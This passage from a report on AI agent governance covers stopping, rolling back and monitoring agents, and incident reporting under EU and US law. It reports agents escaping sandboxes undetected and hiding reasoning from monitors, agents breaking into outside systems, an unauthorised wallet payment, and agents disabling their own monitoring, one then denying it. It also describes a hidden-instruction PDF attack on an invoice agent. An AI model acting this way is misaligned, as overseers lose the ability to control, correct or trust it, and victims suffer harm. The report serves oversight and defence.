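Gardhouse and colleagues object that a kill-switch requires people to anticipate the events that should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent works in new situations. This is a good argument against relying on automatic triggers. A person can press a button for an unforeseen reason, but only after recognising that something is wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is feasible. The words "as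 appropriate and proportionate" give regulators some discretion. A provider cannot make a sent payment reversible, but it can add a checkpoint before the agent sends the payment.

Reviewers may also hesitate because stopping an agent causes obvious disruption, while the harm it prevents may never become visible. If the clerk stops all payments on the last day of the month over a false alarm, forty suppliers will complain. The EDPS recommends giving operators formal authority to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. The furniture maker could put this authority in writing and practise stopping the agent twice a year, which would also show whether the stop button still works.

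### Undoing its actions

Stopping an agent does not repair what it has already done. How much a company can undo depends on the action, and often on whether somebody outside the company agrees:

| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ledger entry | A correcting entry | Decisions that someone based on the wrong figure |
| Paying a genuine supplier twice | A refund, or a deduction from the next bill | A shortage of cash in the meantime |
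| Paying a fraudster | A request to the receiving bank to return the money | Usually a loss, if the fraudster has already moved it |
| Sending a confidential price to a rival | A request to delete the email | The rival's knowledge of the price |

Restoring a backup, often called a rollback, can undo a long series of errors at once, but as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it requires a clearly defined safe state to return to. Restoring the furniture maker's ledger to its nine o'clock state would remove the agent's mistakes along with every correct entry made since then. The bank's records would not change, so the restored ledger would omit payments that had left the account. Correcting the wrong entries one by one is slower, but it keeps the ledger consistent with the bank statement.

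Companies can make some irreversible actions reversible for a while by delaying them. If the payment tool holds every payment until five o'clock, a clerk who discovers a false account number at three can cancel the payment. An email can wait ten minutes in an outbox, and a deleted file can stay in a recycle bin for thirty days. But an agent that buys scarce timber at auction cannot delay its bids, so the company would have to cap its losses with a lower spending limit or have a person approve the maximum bid beforehand.

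## Automated monitoring during operation

The invoice agent makes about 800 tool calls a day, far more than a clerk can watch. A monitor is a program, sometimes another AI model, that follows an agent's actions and blocks them or raises alarms. The AI Act will require companies to monitor high-risk systems in use, but companies can choose how. Like the rules on logs and human oversight, this requirement will cover the recruitment agent but not the invoice agent.

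### Duties of deployers and providers

Article 26(5) will apply to the recruitment agent from 2 December 2027. The furniture maker will have to monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider of what it finds. If the furniture maker has reason to think that the agent, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay. For example, the owner might notice in March that no applicant with a foreign diploma has reached the shortlist since Christmas. This could be coincidence or discrimination, but the duty applies once the owner has reason to suspect a risk, even without proof.

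Article 72 gives providers a broader duty called post-market monitoring. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the monitoring includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, which matters for agents that exchange messages with other agents.

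A single deployer rarely has enough cases to recognise a pattern. If the recruitment agent misreads 2% of CVs, a company with sixty applicants will have about one misread CV and may never notice it. A provider with 500 such customers could find about 600, and might see that most of them have a two-column layout. But the provider will find them only if it can see its customers' data or the customers report the errors. Article 72 mentions deployers as a possible source of data but does not give providers a clear power to demand it, so providers and customers have to agree in the contract what customers will share.

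Neither article specifies how often monitoring must happen or how quickly someone must respond to an alarm. Gardhouse and colleagues read the deployer's duty as little more than passive observation. A furniture maker could perhaps comply by checking the shortlists once a week. That may be enough when the owner reads every shortlist anyway, but it would be far too slow for an agent that pays bills. IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually and monitoring them continuously, because nobody can anticipate every risk. For example, the invoice agent might start with five familiar suppliers.

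### Methods of monitoring

| Method | Input | Decision | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One proposed tool call | Whether it breaks a set limit | Allow, reject or hold |
| Sequence policy | The proposed call and the steps before it | Whether the combination breaks a rule | Allow, reject or hold |
| Anomaly detection | Counts, amounts and times from many tasks | How far the activity is from the usual pattern | A score, with an alarm above a threshold |
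| AI reviewer | Tool calls, the text the agent read and perhaps its written reasoning | Whether the conduct fits the task and the company's policy | A verdict, usually with a reason |

The 5,000-euro limit in the payment tool is a fixed rule, and such rules work best outside the agent. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that nobody can independently audit or update a check that is part of the agent's own code, and that an agent able to write code could in principle bypass such a check.

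A fixed rule can't detect a violation that consists of several permitted steps. Suppose the furniture maker has promised the timber merchant to keep its prices confidential, and a new sawmill writes to offer oak:

| Step | Action | Result of checking this step alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the sawmill's email, which asks what the company pays now | Allow: the agent may read the mailbox |
| 2 | Search the ledger for recent purchases of oak | Allow: the agent may read the ledger |
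| 3 | Reply that the company pays 80 euros a board and invite a better offer | Allow: the agent may answer suppliers |

The agent has broken the promise without exceeding its permissions. No fraudster was involved, and a buyer who did not know about the promise might have sent the same reply. A content filter that looks for bank details or personal data would also let the email through, because a price is not sensitive by itself.

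Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that take the earlier steps into account. In a simplified notation:

p = π(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

Here *p* is the probability that the proposed step would violate a policy, and π is a fixed procedure that always gives the same result for the same input. The state of the organisation includes facts such as which suppliers have a confidentiality agreement. At step 3, *p* would be close to 1, so the software would hold the email for a clerk. If the agent sent the same sentence to the timber merchant, *p* would be close to 0, although the tool call would be almost identical. Ordinary access control is a special case in which π ignores the earlier steps. An instruction in the prompt does not count as a check in this scheme.

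Writing a good sequence policy is harder than the formula suggests. The invoice agent searches the ledger during almost every task, so a rule that held every email after a ledger search would hold nearly all of them. The software would have to label each price with the supplier it came from, and hold an email only if it would send that price to someone else. The label would also have to stay with the price in the agent's memory, since a price the agent noted on Monday might appear in an email on Friday.

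Kaptein and colleagues present no experimental results, and they list the calibration of risk as an open problem. Calibration matters little for a strict rule, where *p* is 0 or 1, but if a company wants to allow steps with a 2% risk and hold those with a 5% risk, somebody has to show that those percentages are accurate. The case for monitoring sequences of actions is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of scoring them. OpenAI has reached a similar view about agents that work for hours or weeks, where monitoring individual actions no longer reveals what the whole series is intended to achieve.

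Anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to write down the violation in advance. The software learns what is normal and measures the distance from it. If the invoice agent sends an average of 40 emails a day, with a standard deviation of 6, and one day sends 70:

(70 − 40) / 6 = 5

Five standard deviations is a large departure, and many systems would raise an alarm at three. But the agent may only be chasing missing order numbers, as it does at the end of each month. The method can also miss errors that were present while the software was learning. If the agent was already paying some bills twice then, duplicate payments count as normal and won't raise an alarm.

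Some judgements require reading what the agent wrote. If it tells a supplier "we will sort this out", it may be offering a courtesy or accepting liability for a late payment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that one frontier agent is now typically used to review the actions and reasoning of another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes such monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sensibly suggests using fixed rules for conduct that a company explicitly forbids and AI reviewers for ambiguous cases. The paper illustrates this approach with a customer-service agent but does not test it.

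The best evidence for AI reviewers so far is Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, in which the automated check caught far more than the human testers did. But an AI reviewer reads the same supplier emails as the agent, so it is exposed to the same hidden instructions. It may also share the agent's blind spots, as the two agents in Project Vend did. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They propose testing separately whether the monitors cover every setting, would detect a rogue agent, and can themselves be trusted. A furniture maker can't run such tests, so it should keep the payment limit in force whatever the AI reviewer concludes.

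### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the accounting-software company monitors its agents for all its customers. Together they take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

real alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The monitor correctly clears 99% of harmless actions, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the day's 1,009 alarms take 84 hours, a full day's work for about eleven people. One person could review them all in a day by spending 30 seconds on each, but would have to find nine real alarms among a thousand false ones and would probably soon approve everything. The monitor would still miss one harmful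 action a day.

The company could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then usually miss more harmful actions. For half the alarms to be real while the monitor still caught nine harmful actions, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

A second check helps more. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor examines only the 1,009 flagged actions and passes on 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 8 real and 50 false alarms would remain, and a person could review them in under five hours. The company would catch 81% of the harmful actions instead of 90%. These figures assume the two monitors make independent mistakes. If both use the same model, the second may repeat many of the first's errors.

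OpenAI uses a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a first layer of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. An AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and people respond at the end. This order saves computing power because the least demanding check examines everything and the more demanding ones examine only a small remainder. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* puts the full system's overhead at about 20% of the computing power it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the figure concerns internal research and that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

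Measuring what a monitor misses is hard when harm is rare. Suppose one of the roughly 99,000 actions that raised no alarm at the software company was harmful. If the company reviewed a random 1,000 of them, it would have about a 1% chance of finding the harmful one. The company therefore has to plant test cases, as with the clerk. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

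Automatic blocking removes the queue of alarms but turns each false alarm into an interruption. A monitor that wrongly blocks 1% of tool calls would interrupt a growing share of longer tasks. For an invoice that takes four calls, with independent errors:

1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 3.9%

The furniture maker would have about eight good invoices held up each day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agent was about to do. If an alarm has a 0.9% chance of being real, letting through a flagged payment of 4,800 euros has an expected cost of about 43 euros. If delaying a genuine payment by a few hours costs 5 euros in staff time and annoyance, the company should hold the payment. A wrong ledger entry that costs 20 euros to correct has an expected cost of 18 cents, so the software should let the entry through and put it on a list for Friday.

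The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an alarm. In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule for its research that pauses work unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A slow response therefore delays OpenAI's own work. A similar rule would suit the invoice agent's payments, which can usually wait an afternoon.

### What a monitor can learn from written reasoning

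A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning may spot a bad plan in time to intervene before the agent acts on it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

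*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the monitoring of written reasoning into a sequence of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm. The paper proposes an indicator for each condition, so that when several worsen at once, the earliest affected condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. Publishing these indicators would help customers more than a general assurance that a developer monitors its models, because even an excellent monitor could miss a plan that the model never wrote down.

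Recent tests give reason to worry about unwritten reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises AISI's December findings. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling what their reasoning showed when researchers asked them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

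AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs, because it refused to try in 64% of them. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would misbehave, but they are good evidence that watching actions alone has become less reliable against a capable model that is trying to escape.

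The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also found their newest models harder to monitor than earlier ones. It adds that agents in OpenAI's tests wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them that a monitor was watching.

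AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Much of the invoice agent's misconduct would be hard to hide, since a payment to the wrong account appears on the bank statement whatever reasoning the agent wrote beforehand. Unwritten reasoning matters more for an agent that does open-ended research or writes software, where a harmful step can look like ordinary work. A company that uses such an agent should restrict what the agent can access, and treat written reasoning that shows no misconduct as weak evidence of good conduct.

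### Teams of agents

A monitor that tracks each agent separately can miss a violation when several agents divide the work. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. Suppose the advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, so a monitor can detect the violation only if it tracks the steps of both.

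Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. If the furniture maker splits its invoice agent in two, the agent that reads the bills may leave the account number for the payment agent to check, while the payment agent treats it as already verified. The instructions should name the agent responsible for that check. For something as simple as an account number, the company can avoid the problem by having the payment tool compare it with the approved list.

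### Central halt systems

A monitor that detects a problem needs a way to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes an approach that combines monitoring with aligned models, sandboxes and safeguards that block dangerous requests. For research, the company has also built a central system to track and stop its models' work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

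凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how the monitoring system stops a job by sending its identifier to Control Room. An agent needs new output from its model for every further step, and each request for output has to pass a permission check. Once Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the check fails and the model produces nothing more. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of looking them up at every request. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

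This design works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program, because every program depends on the same source of model output. It also fails closed, meaning that the models it covers stop if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. That is a sensible default for research, where a false stop mainly wastes time, but it would be a poor one for an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation.

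The 35 seconds begin only after a person or program has decided to stop the job, and the time before that decision can be much longer. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a case from 20 September in which a research agent gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. Human judgement accounted for most of the delay, and a 30-minute rule is meant to shorten that part.

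Halting the model doesn't halt programs the agent has already started, so the furniture maker would still need the separate stop in its payment tool. At 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, a 35-second delay would rarely let through more than one further payment. If an agent made 50 payments a minute, the same delay would let through about 29.

### Who should do the monitoring

Only the model developer can use activation probes, because the probes require access to the model's internal state. The developer also has the best view of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the reasoning that vendors showed their customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic's software could return the full text or a summary, but for its most capable models the default setting left the reasoning out. A company that builds an agent on these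 models may therefore be unable to monitor the original reasoning.

But the developer doesn't know whether eighty oak boards arrived on Tuesday, so it could read every word of the agent's reasoning about invoice 1204 and still fail to notice that the order was fictitious. The furniture maker can find out by asking the warehouse. The accounting-software company can write rules for the tool calls and compare hundreds of customers, but a promise of confidentiality to one timber merchant won't appear in its data unless the furniture maker enters it.

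The most practical division gives each party the checks that only it has the information to run. The developer would monitor reasoning and internal states, the software company would run the rules and sequence policies, and the furniture maker would compare the results with its bank statement and deliveries. However, each company may assume that another has dealt with an alarm, so the contract should name who receives each type of alarm and set a deadline for a response. It should also require the software company to tell the furniture maker when a monitor is switched off, since the furniture maker would have no other way of knowing.

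The AI Act doesn't fully match this division. Article 26(5) covers the deployer of a high-risk system and Article 72 covers its provider, but neither covers the developer of the model inside it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must separately assess and reduce that risk, but this doesn't necessarily require telling a furniture maker about a suspicious payment.

Monitoring becomes harder still when the timber merchant also has an agent. Reid and colleagues include among the risks of such interactions communication that drifts beyond what humans can read, and oversight that becomes overloaded before anyone can intervene. The furniture maker can reduce the first risk by accepting only structured messages, such as an invoice number and a date, from other companies' agents.

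### The cost in privacy

A monitor can only assess data it has access to, which for an invoice agent includes suppliers' names, bank details and complaints. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses. After release, it also combines information from several accounts to find people who misuse its models. This is useful against a fraudster with many accounts, but it also means that software examines the correspondence of many people who have done nothing wrong.

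False alarms reduce privacy further. In the example with 100,000 actions a day, people would open about 1,000 harmless records daily to find nine harmful ones. A more accurate monitor therefore also protects privacy, as does a second automated check that clears most false alarms before a person reads any records.

The monitoring also covers the clerk. Using records of the clerk's approvals to catch a faulty agent is easy to justify, but using an AI system to evaluate the clerk's performance is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. If the furniture maker added a report on the clerk's performance to a program it bought for safety, it could end up with a high-risk system in its accounts department.

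Some methods need much less personal data than others. Checking a payment against the limit requires only the amount, and checking it against the approved list requires only the account number. The company could run these checks on every action and send the full text of an email to an AI reviewer only when the email goes to a new address or another check raises an alarm. This approach would miss more problems than a monitor that reads everything, especially badly worded promises to familiar suppliers. That is probably acceptable for a furniture maker, but a bank whose agents negotiate loans would have good reason to read more.

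## Reporting and investigating incidents

If the invoice agent pays 4,800 euros to a criminal, the furniture maker has to stop the agent, call the bank and find out what went wrong. It probably won't have to report the agent's failure under any AI law. The main reporting duties cover high-risk systems and the most powerful models, and most apply only after severe harm.

### Who must report, and when

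| | AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Signatory whose general-purpose model has systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Large developer of a frontier model |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model to evade its developer's controls | Much the same as in California |
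| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened |
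| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authority | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | State Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| What the public learns | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Annual reports by the office |
| Status | Adopted; in practice from 2 December 2027 | Voluntary; in use since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

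Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents even if they haven't signed the Code, which is voluntary. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires them to report "without undue delay". The Code specifies this deadline in days, so developers that haven't signed have more room to argue about when a report is due.

Article 73 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus's delay for high-risk systems should in practice postpone it too. A deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

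The guidance on Article 73 is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments that September. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Companies have good reason to want one because the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, as DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out. For example, the Act doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as serious harm to property.

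### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, whose task was to research medical spending, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
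|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

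In its email, OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister said no personal information appeared to be among them (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

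Article 73 could not have applied, since the agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market and the duty had not yet taken effect. California's law probably didn't apply either, because nobody died or was injured and the harm was far from catastrophic. The EU Code is the most likely to have applied. It required a report within five days of 12 August if the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach and the Code covers a model that OpenAI was using internally.

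That report would have gone to European authorities. None of the four duties requires a company to warn the victim, even though only Services Australia could repair its own server. A rule requiring companies to warn victims within the same five days would have brought the warning forward from 10 September to 17 August. The agency would still have waited 59 days, because the deadline would run from when the company became aware of the break-in, and OpenAI took 54 days to document it.

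OpenAI was also slow to notice the July break-in at Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. If the deadline period for reporting starts when a company notices an incident, companies that monitor their agents badly get more time to report. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to search their records at fixed intervals, or by starting the deadline period when a competent company would have noticed the incident.

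### Incidents in tests and internal work

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 past test runs, six of which involved such access, according to TechSpot. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

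Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that case, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

A break-in at another company fits the Code's cybersecurity category reasonably well, so Anthropic may have had to report it to the AI Office within five days of recognising what had happened. Reports under the Code are private, so the public disclosure doesn't show whether Anthropic met that deadline. California would probably not have required a report. No one was injured, and the state's category for deceptive models is a poor fit because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

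OpenAI has published more cases than Anthropic, but under rules it wrote itself. It released those rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September with six reports. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published 19 reports a month later, most of them about events in May or June that it had discovered or disclosed months afterwards.

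One of them resembles a failure of the invoice agent. In a test on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the wallet to make an unauthorised payment to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the model raised the question of permission and then described the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. No duty in the table required a report unless the sum was very large.

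Two cases from October come closer to the legal threshold. Agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while working on internal coding tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of them then denied it. California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

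Ordinary coding work is not such a test. The agent's false denial may count as deception, though it came after the agent had weakened the monitoring. The requirement about catastrophe is the hardest to meet. OpenAI did not rate the cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). On that assessment, it did not have to report them to California. If the cases did qualify, OpenAI had 15 days to report them, and from January it would have 72 hours to report a similar case in New York. The developer makes the assessment itself, and an authority that receives no report has little reason to question it.

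### The data an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method from aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the pilot's error back to the organisation that made it likely. They sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups and link each group to the data that would confirm it or rule it out:

| Group | Possible causes | Useful data |
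|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, the software around the model | Technical documentation, a record of changes, logs from each component |
| Context | An unclear task, unsuitable tools or permissions, false or hostile information | The user's request, the text the agent read, the state of each tool and any errors |
| Behaviour, or "cognitive errors" | Failure to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly | Written reasoning, responses and tool calls |

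Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that it has a human-like mind. Their groups of causes can overlap, and they are most useful for finding different ways to fix the same failure. If an agent acts on malicious text from a web page, its provider could filter the text, its deployer could block the page, and the model developer could train the model to resist such instructions.

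The paper also recommends that a report contain the exact versions of the model and system, a description of the tools, and logs without sensitive details. The company should keep the complete logs and the record of changes in case investigators ask for them. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the system so that they can rerun the incident.

Public information is rarely enough to explain why an incident happened. In 2025, security researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could suggest causes in all three groups from the published material, but could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate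 prompts and the model's written reasoning.

Such records may no longer exist by the time anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some Anthropic and OpenAI customers could arrange for nothing to be stored. If the timber merchant waits 45 days before asking about an unpaid bill, the model developer may already have deleted its copy.

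### A wrong payment with three causes

Suppose the furniture maker has recently connected a tool that lets its invoice agent edit supplier records, and the fraudster's PDF with hidden text arrives. The agent changes the timber merchant's account number and pays 4,800 euros. Three weeks later the merchant complains, and an investigator finds three contributing causes:

| Cause | Group | Who could have prevented it | Evidence |
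|---|---|---|---|
| The text-extraction software passed invisible text to the model | System | Accounting-software company | The extractor's input and output; its record of changes |
| The agent had permission to change bank details | Context | Furniture maker | The permission policy in force that morning |
| The model treated part of an invoice as an instruction | Behaviour | Model developer | The text the model received, its written reasoning and its tool calls |

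Removing any one of these causes would have prevented the loss. Each company could therefore blame another and be right.

The investigator can check the explanation by rerunning the agent in a test account. Suppose the agent changes the account number in 30 of 100 runs with the hidden text, and never without it. This would be strong evidence that the text contributed, even though the agent ignored it in most runs.

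It is harder to decide whether a recent model update caused the loss. Suppose the old version follows the hidden text in 20 of 100 runs, and treat these rates as exact. The update has raised the risk by half. If it made no run safer, the share of successful frauds that would not have succeeded with the old version is:

(30% − 20%) / 30% ≈ 33%

No one can tell from any log whether the merchant's invoice belongs to that third. The old model would probably have paid the fraudster too. If the law required a proven causal link between the update and a particular loss, the software company might never have to report an update that increased successful fraud by 50% across all its customers.

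In practice, the effects of individual changes are often hard to separate. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage, so a rule that applies only once a cause is proven would often require a method that investigators don't yet have.

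Article 73 avoids the worst of this problem because it covers harm that follows "directly or indirectly" and requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until it informs the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For the invoice agent, that would mean saving the old version before installing a repair.

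The remaining weakness is the definition of a serious incident, which covers an event only if the system's failure led to the harm. A provider can therefore argue that it was not aware of an incident until it understood the cause. A final version of the Commission's guidance could close this gap by starting the reporting period when the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. New York takes a similar approach.

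The furniture maker would not have to file a report under Article 73, because its agent is not high-risk and 4,800 euros is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. Data-protection law might still require a report, because the merchant is a sole trader and someone has caused an unauthorised change to his bank details. If that change poses a risk to him, the furniture maker must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, under the GDPR.

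### Near misses and silence

If a clerk had noticed the new account number and stopped the payment, the same three faults would have existed but caused no loss. Article 73 would not cover such a near miss even in a high-risk system, because nobody suffered harm. California's category for deceptive models is a partial exception, since it requires a higher risk but no injury. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition, which includes events that could have caused harm.

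Near misses are valuable because they are more common than losses. If one attack in twenty gets past every check, there are on average 19 near misses for each loss. A software company that collects reports of near misses as well as losses might repair its text extractor before anyone loses money. But a legal duty to report every blocked payment would overwhelm an authority with reports of routine fraud. It makes more sense for customers to report near misses to the provider, and for the provider to tell the authority about patterns that affect several customers or reveal a new kind of failure.

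Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it had considered the incident similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and believed that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting cases that don't look like security incidents.

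The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which sets deadlines, but acknowledges that the wiki incident fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. This poor fit is a fair defence against the charge that OpenAI missed a legal deadline. It explains the company's silence less well, since OpenAI could have published voluntarily, as it began to do nine days after Nolan's article.

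Disclosing an incident can expose a company to investigations and lawsuits. The Next Web also reports that 15 states had demanded the preservation of evidence about the Hugging Face break-in, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. Ezell and colleagues say uncertainty about liability is one reason companies may report less than they know. According to act legal, the Commission has tried to reduce this fear among providers of general-purpose models by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps companies with regulators, but it doesn't stop customers from suing.

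Uneven disclosure also makes public counts of incidents misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These figures reflect which companies publish more than whose agents misbehave. Companies shared two further incidents anonymously, which suggests that confidentiality can lead companies to disclose incidents they would otherwise keep private.

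Confidential reports work well for learning about causes, but a victim needs to know who was affected and what to repair. The furniture maker can ask for this information in its contract. The software company would have to warn the furniture maker within three days of suspecting a fault in the version it uses, even if the fault has so far harmed only another customer. In return, the furniture maker would report its own near misses, including the hostile PDF, so that the software company could test its other customers' agents against it.

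## Auditing systems that take actions

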